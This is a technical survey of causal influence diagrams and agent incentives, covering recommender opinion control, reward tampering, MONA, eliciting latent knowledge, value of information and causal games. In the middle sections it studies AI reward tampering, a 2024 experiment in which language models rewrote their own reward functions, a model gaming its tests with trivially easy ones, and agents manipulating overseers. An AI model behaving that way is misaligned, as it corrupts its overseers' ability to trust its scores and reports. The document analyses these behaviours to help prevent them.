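Suppose a drug cures a patient known to be ill, who would otherwise stay ill. Recovery is worth 1 and the drug's adverse effects reduce the payoff by 0.2, so prescribing it is best, with a payoff of 0.8. If the patient had the adverse effects but stayed ill, as they would without treatment, the payoff would be −0.2. Recovery therefore has an instrumental control incentive. Prescribing the drug also reduces the pharmacy's stock, but the stock doesn't affect the payoff, so this change is a side effect of the decision and there is no incentive to control the stock.

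A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either D has no effect on X, so that X_d = X, or X has no effect on the payoff, and in both cases the two expectations are equal. The test is complete because, when the path exists, every variable on it can copy the one before, making the final payoff equal to D. The test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because information links lead into the decision and a directed path that starts at D can't return to it.

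*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives an earlier version of the test. In its school example, the diagram admits a control incentive on a student's class attendance and test result, but not on the student's illness.

### Recommending posts

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a program that chooses posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The program has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts can change those opinions, and the posts and the changed opinions together determine the clicks. The path

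posts → changed opinions → clicks

shows that the diagram admits an incentive to control the user's opinions. The original opinions and the program's model of them have only value of control, because the posts come too late to affect them.

To see how this could work, suppose that the program can show political or apolitical posts, and that only the political ones change opinions:

| Posts | Opinions | Chance of a click |
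|---|---|---|
| Political | changed by the political posts | 0.6 |
| Political | original | 0.4 |
| Apolitical | original | 0.5 |

The best policy is to show political posts, which gives a click rate of 0.6. If the user saw the same posts but kept the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones, the rate would be only 0.4. Political posts are the better choice only because they change the user's opinions.

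The redesigned program instead earns utility from the number of clicks that a separate model predicts based on the user's original opinions. Apolitical posts give the higher expected utility, 0.5 compared with 0.4, so the program shows them. The user's changed opinions no longer affect the utility, so the program has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so it continues to pick posts that interest the user.

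The redesign removes the program's incentive to change people's opinions, but the program may still change them. If users with their original opinions clicked on political posts 55% of the time, the redesigned program would show those posts and change people's opinions just as much as before. The model must also predict what users would click with their original opinions. If it is trained on people whose opinions the program has already changed, the incentive can return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

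### Agents that can change their own rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the reward function scores what an agent does, and training favours actions that lead to high scores. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats the reward function as a variable in the diagram, since a capable agent might be able to alter it. The path action → reward function → reward then shows a possible incentive to tamper with the reward function.

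In one example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain squares. To get the highest score, it changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushes both into the goal area.

One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. If it takes into account that a new function would change its later actions, it has an incentive to keep the current one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as if it will always pursue its current rewards, no path leads from later reward functions to the score it is maximising. It then collects diamonds and neither avoids the user nor tampers with the rewards.

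This result also requires other arrows to be missing. For instance, the reward function must not affect the world directly. If others could read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

A different remedy treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. The agent can't change that function, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this can be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

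There is some evidence of tampering in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models were trained on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to cheat at. In new settings, the models then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of trials, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, such training may not arise naturally, so the experiment is better evidence that models can learn to tamper than that they usually will.

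### Training for one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the control test to justify a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so training can reinforce an early action because it makes later rewards easier to get. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In the diagram for one action, later states and rewards no longer lead to the utility, so the agent has no incentive to control them. The overseer's approval does lead to the utility, so the agent may still have an incentive to manipulate the overseer.

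In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct and valid, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training led it to write trivially easy tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, better tests. When trained with MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

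Farquhar and colleagues state as a theorem that the ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards. The graph alone shows only that it may have them. The important half of the theorem, which rules out these incentives under MONA, holds for every model with this graph.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

All these incentives are properties of optimal policies, but training may not produce an optimal policy. Even when it does, the system can do things that its objective gives it no incentive to do. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a model trained with MONA may still cheat over several steps, since it may have tendencies that this training didn't give it.

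Several policies may also be optimal in training but behave differently afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study this problem in systems that answer questions. In its example, a program reads weather reports and answers questions about sunshine, which the reports don't measure. The developers can't see the sunshine either, so the diagram has no arrow from it to the training reward. An honest program gives its own best estimate, while another program predicts which answer the evaluators would mark as correct. Both can earn the same reward if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, but their answers differ when the evaluators are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest program, even if all the feedback is correct.

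The tests don't measure how strong an incentive is either. The diagram has the same path whether changing a user's opinions raises the click rate from 0.5 to 0.6 or only to 0.501. Measuring an incentive's strength requires numbers or an experiment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses experiments, adding incentives to running AI agents and measuring whether their behaviour changes.

### A missing arrow

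The verdicts also depend on the graph being right. In the doctor's original diagram, B is nonrequisite if the doctor sees nothing else, because no active path connects the batch to the disease. Now suppose the hospital has two wards of equal size. The older one has more infections and stores its test kits badly:

| Ward | Patients with the disease | Faulty batches |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 30% |
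| New | 20% | 10% |

Overall, half the patients are still ill and one batch in five is still faulty, so checking these two rates separately would reveal nothing wrong with the original diagram. But a faulty batch has a 75% chance of being from the old ward, which makes the probability of disease 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. With a good batch, it is 0.4625. A doctor who sees only B should treat when the batch is faulty and not otherwise, and will be right with probability

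0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.5375 = 0.56.

Seeing B is therefore worth 0.06 rather than 0. When the diagram includes the ward W, the test gives the correct answer because the path B ← W → H → U is active. Leaving W out breaks the rule that disturbances must be independent, because the disturbances for H and B would then share a cause.

B now stays in the minimal reduction, so the diagram admits response incentives on both B and W, and in this model both have one. B now also has value of control. A doctor who could choose how the ward affects the batches would make every batch in the old ward faulty and every batch in the new ward good. The batch would then reveal the ward, and the doctor would be right 80% of the time.

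An unnecessary arrow into a chance or utility node does less harm than a missing one. A function can ignore one of its inputs, so the true model is still a model on the graph with the extra arrow. Anything the test rules out on that graph is therefore irrelevant in the true model, although the test may rule out less. When an analyst isn't sure whether one variable affects another, it is safer to draw the arrow.

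Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know many of the arrows because they built the system. They choose the program's inputs and how to calculate its reward. They still need other evidence to tell whether gender affects grades or whether posts change opinions. These relationships can also change over time, which is hard to show in a fixed diagram. Later researchers have studied how to identify the decisions themselves when nobody has labelled them.

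## Tests for several decisions by one agent (2020 onwards)

The theorems about incentives cover a single decision, but a robot or a trading program makes many, and its early choices can affect what it sees later. Lauritzen and Nilsson had shown that such an agent can safely ignore any observation whose link is missing from the minimal reduction. For about twenty years, nobody knew whether the graph could ever show that other observations were also safe to ignore. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it can't if the diagram is soluble and the observation is a chance event. The question is harder for insoluble diagrams and for memories of the agent's own decisions, and part of it is still open.

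### When a later decision can do the earlier one's job

The proof for one decision uses an example in which the agent receives a utility of 1 if its decision matches a coin toss. If the path from that decision to the utility runs through a second decision, the agent may have no reason to make the first decision depend on the coin.

An exam can illustrate the graph that van Merwijk and colleagues use to show this. A student faces two yes-or-no questions, whose correct answers are Q, and a fair coin toss (X) determines which question the examiner wants answered. Each of two books gives the answer to one question. The student sees the request and borrows a book (D₁). After seeing the request, the book's title (V) and its printed answer (W), the student chooses which question to answer and what to write (D₂). Besides the information links, the arrows are D₁ → V, V → W, Q → W, Q → U, X → U and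 D₂ → U.

In this graph, X → U is an information path for D₁, and D₁ → V → D₂ → U is its control path. The one-decision construction would make V copy D₁ and set U to 1 if the student names the requested question at D₂. It relies on D₂ passing on the value of V. But the student chooses D₂ and can still see the request when doing so. They can borrow any book, then name the requested question and get full utility, so D₁ doesn't need to depend on X.

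The repair is to give the student a reason to use the borrowed book. Let the two correct answers be independent fair coin tosses, Q₀ and Q₁. The book shows only the one whose number is V. At D₂, the student must report a number i and an answer j, and the payoff is

U = [i = X] + [j = Qᵢ],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The student therefore gets one point for answering the requested question and one for a correct answer.

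A student who sees the request before borrowing picks the matching book and always gets 2. A student who doesn't see it in time gets the right book only half the time. With the wrong book, the student does best by guessing the answer to the requested question, which earns 1.5 on average, because answering the other question correctly earns only 1. This student therefore averages (2 + 1.5)/2 = 1.75, so seeing X at D₁ is worth 0.25.

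### The theorem for soluble diagrams

The general result is that, in a soluble diagram with a link X → D from a chance node X to a decision D, X has positive value for D in at least one model on the graph if and only if the minimal reduction still contains the link. The result also applies to a variable that D doesn't yet observe, provided that adding the link leaves the diagram soluble.

The theorem covers diagrams with no forgetting, so it also answers the question Nielsen and Jensen tried to answer in 1999, at least for chance events. For example, when the pig breeder has full records, the minimal reduction keeps the links from all the old test results, so no test that uses only the graph can justify discarding any of them.

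To prove this, van Merwijk and colleagues had to extend the repair to any number of decisions. For a link X → D, they define a *system* as the control path, the information path, and the paths from the information path's colliders to D's observations. One system is enough in a one-decision problem.

With several decisions, a path in the first system may pass through another decision, where the agent needs a separate reason to pass the information on. The exam has two systems. The first is for X → D₁, and its control path enters D₂ through the link V → D₂. The second is for V → D₂. Its control path is D₂ → U, and its information path is V → W ← Q → U, which is active because the student sees W. The point for a correct answer comes from the second system.

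If a path in the second system passes through a third decision, that decision needs a system too, and so on. The result is a *tree of systems*, with the link under study at the root. Every link in the minimal reduction is requisite, so a suitable system always exists. In a soluble diagram, each new system belongs to a later decision than the one before it, so the process ends.

One then works out the best policy from the ends of the tree back to the root, starting with the last decision, which is possible because the diagram is soluble. To get the best payoff, that decision must pass on what it observes. Given this, the decision before it must do the same, and so on back to D, which can't be made optimally without observing X.

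### Maps between diagrams

The argument assumes that the systems don't interfere with one another. In a real graph, one variable may lie on several paths, and the agent might use information meant for one system to bypass the requirements of another. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore transform the graph into a larger one in which the paths are separate, prove the result there, and transfer it to the original graph.

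The two graphs are connected by a map h, called an ID homomorphism, which sends each node of the new graph to a node of the original. It must meet four conditions:

- Chance nodes map to chance nodes, decisions to decisions, and utilities to utilities.
- If the new graph has an arrow A → B, then either the original has the arrow h(A) → h(B), or A and B map to the same node.
- If h(D) observes h(N) in the original, then D observes N in the new graph.
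- If two decisions map to the same decision, one of them observes the other.

For example, one can split the student's last decision into two, choosing a question and then writing an answer. The student observes the request, the title and the book's contents before both decisions, and also knows the chosen question when writing the answer. One can also split the payoff into one node for each point. Mapping each part back to the node it came from satisfies all four conditions.

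Any model on the new graph can then be converted into a model on the original one. Each original node's value is the list of its parts' values, except that a utility node's payoff is the sum of its parts' payoffs. The last two conditions ensure that policies in the two models correspond exactly. Without the third condition, a decision in the original graph might have information that is unavailable to its counterpart and that can replace X. Because the policies correspond, an observation with positive value in the new model also has positive value in the converted one.

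The full proof uses three kinds of change. It copies any node that lies on more than one path, so that each copy carries one message. If an information path starts with an arrow into X, the proof adds a copy of X so that the path starts with an outgoing arrow instead. Finally, it deletes arrows that no system uses, except information links. All these changes satisfy the four conditions, and so does any sequence of them.

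### An assistant that learns from orders

van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a model that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which a human gives a robot an order at each step and the robot then acts. They treat the human's way of giving orders as already fixed, so that each order is a chance event and only the robot makes decisions. The order is the robot's only observation at each step.

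The minimal reduction removes none of these links, so an order can have positive value. For example, suppose only one of two equally likely tasks earns a reward of 1, and the human knows which and orders the robot to do it. The robot succeeds every time if it hears the order and half the time if it doesn't, so the order is worth 0.5.

This makes precise Milli and colleagues' claim that the robot can learn about the reward from orders. The result is the same in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related model in which the human's actions also affect the world directly. This doesn't mean the robot will obey, because an order can be useful evidence of what the human wants even if the best policy sometimes departs from it. An order is useless as evidence if the human picks it at random.

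### Remembering one's own decisions

The theorem excludes links from one decision to another, because the requisite-observation test isn't complete for them. The simplest counterexample has the arrows D → D′, D′ → U and D → U. Suppose someone books a flight (D) to Rome or Paris and later a hotel (D′) in one of the two cities, with a payoff (U) of 1 if the cities match. The path D → U is active, so the test classifies the flight as requisite for the hotel decision. But the traveller can guarantee the payoff without observing which flight was booked, by always choosing Rome for both.

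The same reasoning works for any payoffs on this graph. Lee and Bareinboim note that a single agent always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, since a random policy's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of non-random ones. Under such a policy, D takes one fixed value, so the rule at D′ can assume that value rather than observe it.

If the agent had observations available when making an earlier decision, the value of that decision may vary. Lee and Bareinboim show that the agent can still ignore this value when making a later decision, provided it uses those same observations. The breeder with full records can therefore ignore the old treatments, because the old test results and a fixed plan determine them. The rule for month three then covers 8 cases instead of 32, and the rule for month twelve covers 4,096 instead of more than eight million.

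Dropping the treatments has disadvantages, though. The best rule for month three then depends on the plan for months one and two, so the breeder can't find the rules by working backwards. Without the treatment records, the breeder also may not know if someone forgot a planned injection.

In a game, a player may need to randomise to be unpredictable, which can make remembering a decision valuable. For example, Bob had to submit heads or tails and confirm his choice later. With a record of his first choice, he could choose at random and still confirm it correctly.

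### A message to a forgetful self

Carey and colleagues give an example in which even a lone agent needs to see its earlier decision. The agent sees a fair coin toss, Z, before making its first decision, D₁. When it makes its second decision, D₂, it sees only D₁, and the payoff is 1 if D₂ matches the coin. For instance, someone sees the coin in the evening and can leave a lamp on or off. In the morning they remember nothing, but they see the lamp and bet on the coin.

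If they turn the lamp on for heads and off for tails, they can win every time. Without seeing the lamp, they win half the time, so seeing it is worth 0.5. The first decision could be fixed in advance in the flight example, but here it has to vary with the coin, because the lamp is the only way to pass on what the coin showed.

The diagram is insoluble because the best rule for each decision depends on the rule used for the other. A lit lamp means heads under one evening rule and tails under another, and the evening rule is useful only if the morning rule matches it. Single Policy Updating can get stuck here. If the evening rule is random, every morning rule wins half the time, so the method may settle on betting heads every morning. The lamp then makes no difference, and no change to the evening rule alone can raise the chance of winning above 0.5.

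The theorem for soluble diagrams doesn't apply to this example, and no known criterion rules out the link from D₁ to D₂. Carey and colleagues had to construct a model to show that the link can matter.

### What an agent can discard in an insoluble diagram

In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim gave a criterion that doesn't require solubility. They were studying agents that choose which variables to set as well as which to observe. Setting more variables can lower the agent's reward, because a variable left alone may depend on something the agent can't see. In one of their examples, an agent that sets two variables gets an average reward of at most 0.75, while an agent that sets only the first gets 1, because the second can then respond to a hidden coin toss.

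The criterion uses the separation test for nodes determined by their parents, because a deterministic policy makes each decision a function of its parents. The notation ⌈S⌉ means the set of variables S together with every decision that S determines, step by step, under such a policy.

Suppose a doctor sees a test result T and prescribes a drug. Later, the doctor sees T again, along with a pharmacy record of the drug, and chooses a dose. The payoff depends on both the drug and the dose. Ordinary d-separation does not rule out the record, because the path record ← drug → payoff is active. But T determines the drug, so knowing T blocks the path and the doctor can ignore the record.

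Some observations are useless for a different reason. Suppose that two decisions both see a coin toss that doesn't otherwise affect the payoff. Like the restaurant sign, the coin is requisite for each. But if V(c) is the expected payoff when the coin shows c, then

Σ P(c) V(c) ≤ max over c of V(c).

The agent can therefore pick the better side in advance and always act as if the coin had landed that way. This doesn't contradict the theorem for soluble diagrams, because two simultaneous decisions that affect the same payoff rely on each other.

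Lee and Bareinboim combine these ideas in a general test. Let A be a set of decisions, K the chance observations they will keep, and Z a set containing the rest of their observations. The full version also allows hidden disturbances, which are left out here. One looks for an order of all these variables that meets three conditions:

1. The policy nodes of A are d-separated from the payoff given ⌈A ∪ K⌉.
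2. Each observation in K is d-separated from the earlier members of Z, and from the policy nodes of the earlier decisions in A, given ⌈the earlier members of A and K⌉.
3. The variables that come before each decision in A include all its parents and none of its descendants.

The first condition means that Z gives no further information about the payoff once the choices and the kept observations are known. The second means that Z can affect the kept observations only through the choices. The third keeps the order consistent with what the agent knows when it chooses. If all three hold, the expected payoff separates into a part that doesn't involve Z and a part describing how Z influences the choices.

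The final check starts, for each decision in A, with the set of observations that decision would have left. It then repeatedly adds any implied decision, and any member of Z whose probabilities depend only on variables already in the set. If this recovers all the original observations of every decision in A, the agent can drop Z from all of them without loss. To recover a variable, the agent doesn't have to work out its true value and can use whichever value would be best, as with the coin.

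### A shopkeeper's forgotten order

Lee and Bareinboim work through an abstract example that can be told as a story. On Monday, a shopkeeper sees the weather and orders stock. On Tuesday, the shopkeeper has forgotten the order but sees the demand and a stock report, and sets a price. The report depends on the order and the demand, and also on Monday's weather, because the clerk counts carelessly when it rains. The payoff depends on the order, the demand and the price. The weather doesn't affect demand.

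Every observation is requisite. The report is a clue to the stock order, and the weather affects the report and therefore the price. But the three conditions hold when the variables are ordered weather, demand, stock order, report, price, and demand is the only observation kept.

The final check then goes as follows:

- The weather depends on nothing else, so the shopkeeper can choose the best weather to assume.
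- The assumed weather determines Monday's order, which no longer needs any observation.
- The report depends only on the weather, the order and demand. For each level of demand, the shopkeeper can choose the best report to assume.
- The price then depends only on demand.

The shopkeeper can therefore place the same order every Monday and set Tuesday's price from demand alone. The report was useful only for working out what the order had been, and a fixed order makes that unnecessary.

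### Which condition is necessary

Lee and Bareinboim proved that their criterion is sound, but not that it is complete. Carey and colleagues took up the question in 2024 and proved that the first of the three conditions is necessary, in the following sense. Suppose that a diagram with one payoff has these properties:

- A directed path leads from every decision to the payoff.
- Every observation is requisite for its decision.
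- For every decision D and observation Z of D, the policy node of D is d-connected to the payoff given all the other decisions and observations in the diagram, D itself, and any decisions that these imply. (If Z is itself a decision, one also leaves out anything that only Z observes.)

Then each observation of each decision has positive value in at least one model on the graph. Roughly, the third property is that each observation has a connection to the payoff that no other variable the agent sees can block. The lamp example has all three properties.

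The theorem applies only if every observation in the diagram has the third property, even if the analyst cares about only one link. As in the exam, the proof may need to make passing on information worthwhile at other decisions, which it can do only if the observations at those decisions can matter too.

Insoluble diagrams also needed a new construction, because the agent may be able to work out the answer at an earlier decision and pass it to a later one. Suppose the agent observes a coin Z and a clue W when choosing M, then observes Z and M when choosing D, which must match a hidden bit H. The exclusive-or construction sets W = Z ⊕ H. The agent can then calculate H from Z and W and set M = H, so it doesn't need Z when choosing D.

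Carey and colleagues instead make H a string of two bits and let W show the bit at position Z. D gets a payoff of 1 only if it reports a correct bit of H and that bit's position. M can take only two values, so it can pass on the bit but not the position, which D has to get from Z. Without Z, the best average payoff is 0.75 rather than 1, so Z is worth 0.25.

With more colliders, each string gives a position in the next string. A string of k bits can pick out one of 2ᵏ positions, so if the first string has 2 bits, the next three have 4, 16 and 65,536 bits. These models are even further from ordinary decision problems than the ones in the single-decision proof.

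### What obstructs a full proof

When the second or third condition fails, Carey and colleagues can still find control and information paths in the graph, but it is hard to build a model in which the information can't reach the decision by another route.

In one example, the final decision sees a coin and another variable that would normally copy it. Carey and colleagues make the copy slightly unreliable. One part of the payoff gives 10 for reporting a hidden bit together with its number, and another gives up to 1. With the coin, the best average total is 10.99. Without the coin, the decision relies on the copy, which gives the wrong number one time in a hundred, though the reported bit is still correct in half of those cases. These errors lower the average by 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the total can't exceed 10.95 and the coin is worth at least 0.04.

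The same method fails when the diagram has two more decisions that the agent can see when it makes the final one. The agent can choose these two so that their exclusive-or equals the coin, while they still do everything else that the payoff rewards. At the final decision, it can then work out the coin from them, so it gets the maximum payoff of 11 whether or not it sees the coin directly.

This shows that the coin is worthless in that model, but another model on the same graph might make it valuable. If none does, a better criterion than Lee and Bareinboim's could rule out more observations. Carey and colleagues concluded that settling the question would take new ideas, and it still appears to be open. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, present the criterion as a sufficient condition for dropping observations, without claiming that it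 finds every observation that can be dropped.

### How much forgetting can cost

Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, study how much an agent in a decision tree can lose by forgetting. They compare the best expected payoff with and without some extra information, and find the largest ratio between the two that any non-negative payoffs could produce.

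Each plan of the better-informed agent gives a graph whose nodes are the outcomes that plan can reach. Two outcomes are joined by an edge if no single plan of the less-informed agent could reach both. The largest ratio is the highest fractional chromatic number among these graphs. This number is a fractional version of the smallest number of colours needed to give joined outcomes different colours. The largest ratio doesn't depend on the probabilities of the chance events, as long as they are all positive.

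Suppose five rooms form a ring, with a door between each pair of neighbours. Someone starts in a random room and must open both of its doors, one after the other. Each door needs a push from one side and a pull from the other. A person who remembers the room always succeeds. A person who recognises only the door in front of them has to use the same action from both sides, so a plan that works in one room fails in both neighbouring rooms. Such a plan can succeed in at most two of the five rooms, so the ratio of the best success probability with memory to that without it is 1 ÷ (2/5) = 2.5.

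The formula also implies that the largest ratio is either 1 or at least 2, because a graph with any conflict has a fractional chromatic number of at least 2. So if the extra information can help at all, it at least doubles what the agent can earn under some payoffs. In the lamp example, the ratio is exactly 2.

Finding the ratio is hard even when the tree is written out in full. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether memory can improve the payoff by a given factor is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. Deciding whether perfect information can improve the payoff by a given factor is NP-complete when the agent already remembers everything it has seen.

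These results leave open whether Lee and Bareinboim's criterion is complete. Berker and colleagues allow a different payoff for every path through the tree, while in an influence diagram the payoff can depend only on the utility node's parents. Memory that could help with unrestricted payoffs may therefore be useless in every model on a particular diagram. For instance, the shopkeeper's stock report would be useful if the payoff depended directly on its contents, but the diagram has no arrow from the report to the payoff.

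## Causal games and how decisions are identified in a system (2021 onwards)

Koller and Milch's test, s-reachability, identifies which other decision rules a player needs to know before choosing. A player usually also needs some facts about chance, such as how common a disease is. In 2021, Hammond and colleagues extended the test to cover these facts. Their version, r-reachability, attaches the extra parent V̂ to any node V, not just to a decision. V is r-reachable from a decision D if, given D and its observations, an active path leads from V̂ to the player's payoffs downstream of D. If V is a chance or utility node, V̂ represents its probabilities or payoffs, and the test shows whether changing them could change which rules are optimal at D. Like s-reachability, r-reachability is sound and complete.

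For the doctor who sees only the test result T, the path B̂ → B → T ← H → U is active, so the frequency of faulty batches matters. If more than half the batches were faulty, the doctor should do the opposite of what the test result suggests. In the hiring game, the share of hard workers is r-reachable from the firm's decision but not from the worker's, because workers know their own temperament.

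### Subgames in a diagram

A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve without solving the rest. In a game tree, it consists of a position and everything that follows, provided that this doesn't separate positions that a player can't tell apart. Hammond and colleagues define subgames in a diagram with r-reachability. A set of nodes can form a subgame if it contains

- every node that is r-reachable from one of its decisions;
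- every node on a directed path between two of its members.

Fixing the values of the nodes outside the set gives a subgame. In the taxi game, the second taxi's decision and payoff form such a set, which has two subgames, one for each place where the first taxi could be waiting.

A diagram can have subgames that the game tree lacks. Suppose the firm in the hiring game cares only about degrees. It gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else, and gets 0 by rejecting the applicant. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm rejects everyone and no worker gets a degree. Workers have no reason to pay for a degree because they would be rejected anyway, and the firm never meets a graduate, so it loses nothing by planning to reject them. But if a graduate did apply, the firm would do better to hire them.

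The tree's only subgame is the whole game, because the firm can't tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one and no smaller branch contains both. In the diagram, the workers' temperament is not r-reachable from the firm's decision, so that decision and the firm's payoff form a subgame by themselves. Rejecting a graduate is not an equilibrium of this subgame.

### Empty threats and small mistakes

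A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that could arise under some policies. It rules out threats a player would not want to carry out, such as the firm's plan to reject graduates. Hammond and colleagues proved that converting a diagram into a tree, or the reverse, preserves the Nash equilibria. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one of the tree, but the tree may have others, as in the firm's case.

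An example from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* shows why one might want a stricter condition still. Robot one fulfils orders in a warehouse and can move quickly or slowly. It may break things if it moves quickly. Robot two sees how fast robot one is moving and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any damage, but it uses energy and halves robot one's average payoff by getting in its way. The average payoffs are:

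| Robot one | Robot two | Robot one's payoff | Robot two's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | patrols | 2 | 5 |
| Quick | doesn't patrol | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | doesn't patrol | 2 | 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols whatever robot one does. But if robot one moved slowly, robot two would lose 1 by patrolling, so this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only if robot one moves quickly. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so it can also move slowly in such an equilibrium.

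If robot two departs from its plan with a small probability ε, robot one gets 2(1 − ε) + 4ε = 2 + 2ε by moving quickly and 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε by moving slowly, so it should move quickly. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium must be robust to such mistakes. It must be the limit of equilibria of games in which every player must give every option some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero.

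This condition can help even when a game has no smaller subgames. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, two security agencies decide at the same time whether to attack each other's computers. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to attack, and also for neither to attack, but only the first remains an equilibrium when the agencies can make small mistakes.

A game with sufficient recall always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. PyCID, an open-source Python library by Hammond and colleagues, uses subgames to find all such equilibria in which no player randomises. It also draws relevance graphs and can convert any diagram into a game tree for the Gambit software to solve.

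### Drawing the mechanisms

The extra parents in these tests are normally temporary, but *Reasoning about Causality in Games* makes them a permanent part of the diagram. In a mechanised graph, every variable has a mechanism node. For a decision, this is called a policy node and represents the decision rule. For any other variable, it represents the variable's probabilities or payoffs. An arrow leads from a mechanism node to a policy node if the mechanism is relevant to choosing the decision rule. These arrows can form cycles, as in the hiring game, where the policy nodes of the worker and the firm point to each other.

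Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, air gets colder with altitude by the same physical law in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Players in a game break this assumption because they may change their decision rules when the payoffs or the other players' decision rules change.

Which mechanisms are relevant depends on how the players choose. s-reachability suits players who choose well at every observation, including ones that will never occur. If players only have to do as well as possible on average, they can choose anything at observations that never occur. A mechanism is then also relevant to D if it is d-connected to D's observations, because it can affect which of them occur. For such players, even the worker's rule depends on the share of hard workers, because if every worker is hard-working, any instruction for lazy workers is optimal. Koller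 and Milch added their extra condition in 2003 to exclude this kind of dependence.

### The same lottery, announced and unannounced

A causal game is a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows show causes, whatever policies the players use. If an intervention comes before the players choose their policies, they know about it and can adapt, but if it comes afterwards, they keep the policies they have already chosen.

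The hiring game shows the difference. The payoffs are the same as before. A worker gets 5 for a job, and the firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard one. Getting a degree reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and half the workers are now hard-working. In one equilibrium, half the hard workers and none of the lazy ones get a degree, and the firm hires every graduate and 80% of the other applicants.

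Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament:

| | The firm hires | Workers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery | all graduates and 80% of others | 4 |
| Lottery the firm doesn't know about | all graduates and 80% of others | 3.75 |
| Lottery announced in advance | everyone | 4.25 |

If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still treats the lack of a degree as a sign of laziness. If it does know, it realises that a degree is no longer evidence of anything. On average, it then gains 0.5 by hiring an applicant and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everyone. The same lottery therefore makes workers worse off if the firm doesn't know about it and better off if it does.

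In the mechanised graph, the unannounced lottery is an intervention on the worker's decision, which has no arrow to the firm's policy node. The announced lottery is an intervention on the worker's policy node, which does have an arrow to the firm's policy node.

Such questions can have several answers, because a game can have several equilibria. In another equilibrium of the hiring game, nobody gets a degree and the firm hires everyone without one. The firm could plan to hire any share q of graduates, since it never meets any. A worker secretly forced to go to university would then receive 5q − 1.5 on average, which ranges from −1.5 to 3.5. The answer to a question about a causal game is therefore a set with one value for each equilibrium, unless there is a reason to pick a particular equilibrium.

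One can also ask what would have happened to particular people if something had been different. In the equilibrium from the table, a worker chosen at random and secretly sent to university would average 3.5. Those who don't go would have averaged only about 3.33 if they had been secretly sent, because two-thirds of them are lazy. Questions like this need a version of the game built on a structural causal model. If the players would have known about the change, one must also decide which equilibrium they would have played instead. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* normally recalculates every rule, but also describes a method that keeps any rule the change couldn't have affected.

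### Players who forget

Fox and colleagues distinguish forgetful players, who don't remember what they saw or chose earlier, from absent-minded players, who don't remember whether they have already made a decision.

Bob is forgetful, since he must submit heads or tails and later confirm a choice he no longer remembers. His game with Alice has no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, Alice would have to randomise, since otherwise Bob would pick the winning side both times and she would want to switch. She will randomise only if heads and tails are equally good for her, which requires Bob to submit two heads as often as two tails. If he picks heads with probability p the first time and q the second, then pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so q = 1 − p. His two answers then disagree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 0.5. He loses 1 whenever they disagree, and his other wins and losses cancel out,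 so he averages −0.5 at best. But he could average at least 0 by always answering heads or always answering tails, whichever does better against Alice.

The problem disappears if Bob can toss a coin before the game to choose between two complete plans, "heads both times" and "tails both times". Choosing a plan at random in this way is called a mixed policy. In the diagram, the coin is an extra node with arrows to both of his decisions. A mixed policy may be impractical because the number of complete plans can be very large.

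Absent-mindedness causes a different problem. In a well-known example, a driver gets 0 for taking the first exit from a motorway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. In the mechanised graph, a single policy node has arrows to both decisions. A driver who follows a fixed plan will either take the first exit and get 0, or never exit and get 1. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 each time gets

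(1/3) × 0 + (2/3)(1/3) × 4 + (2/3)² × 1 = 4/3.

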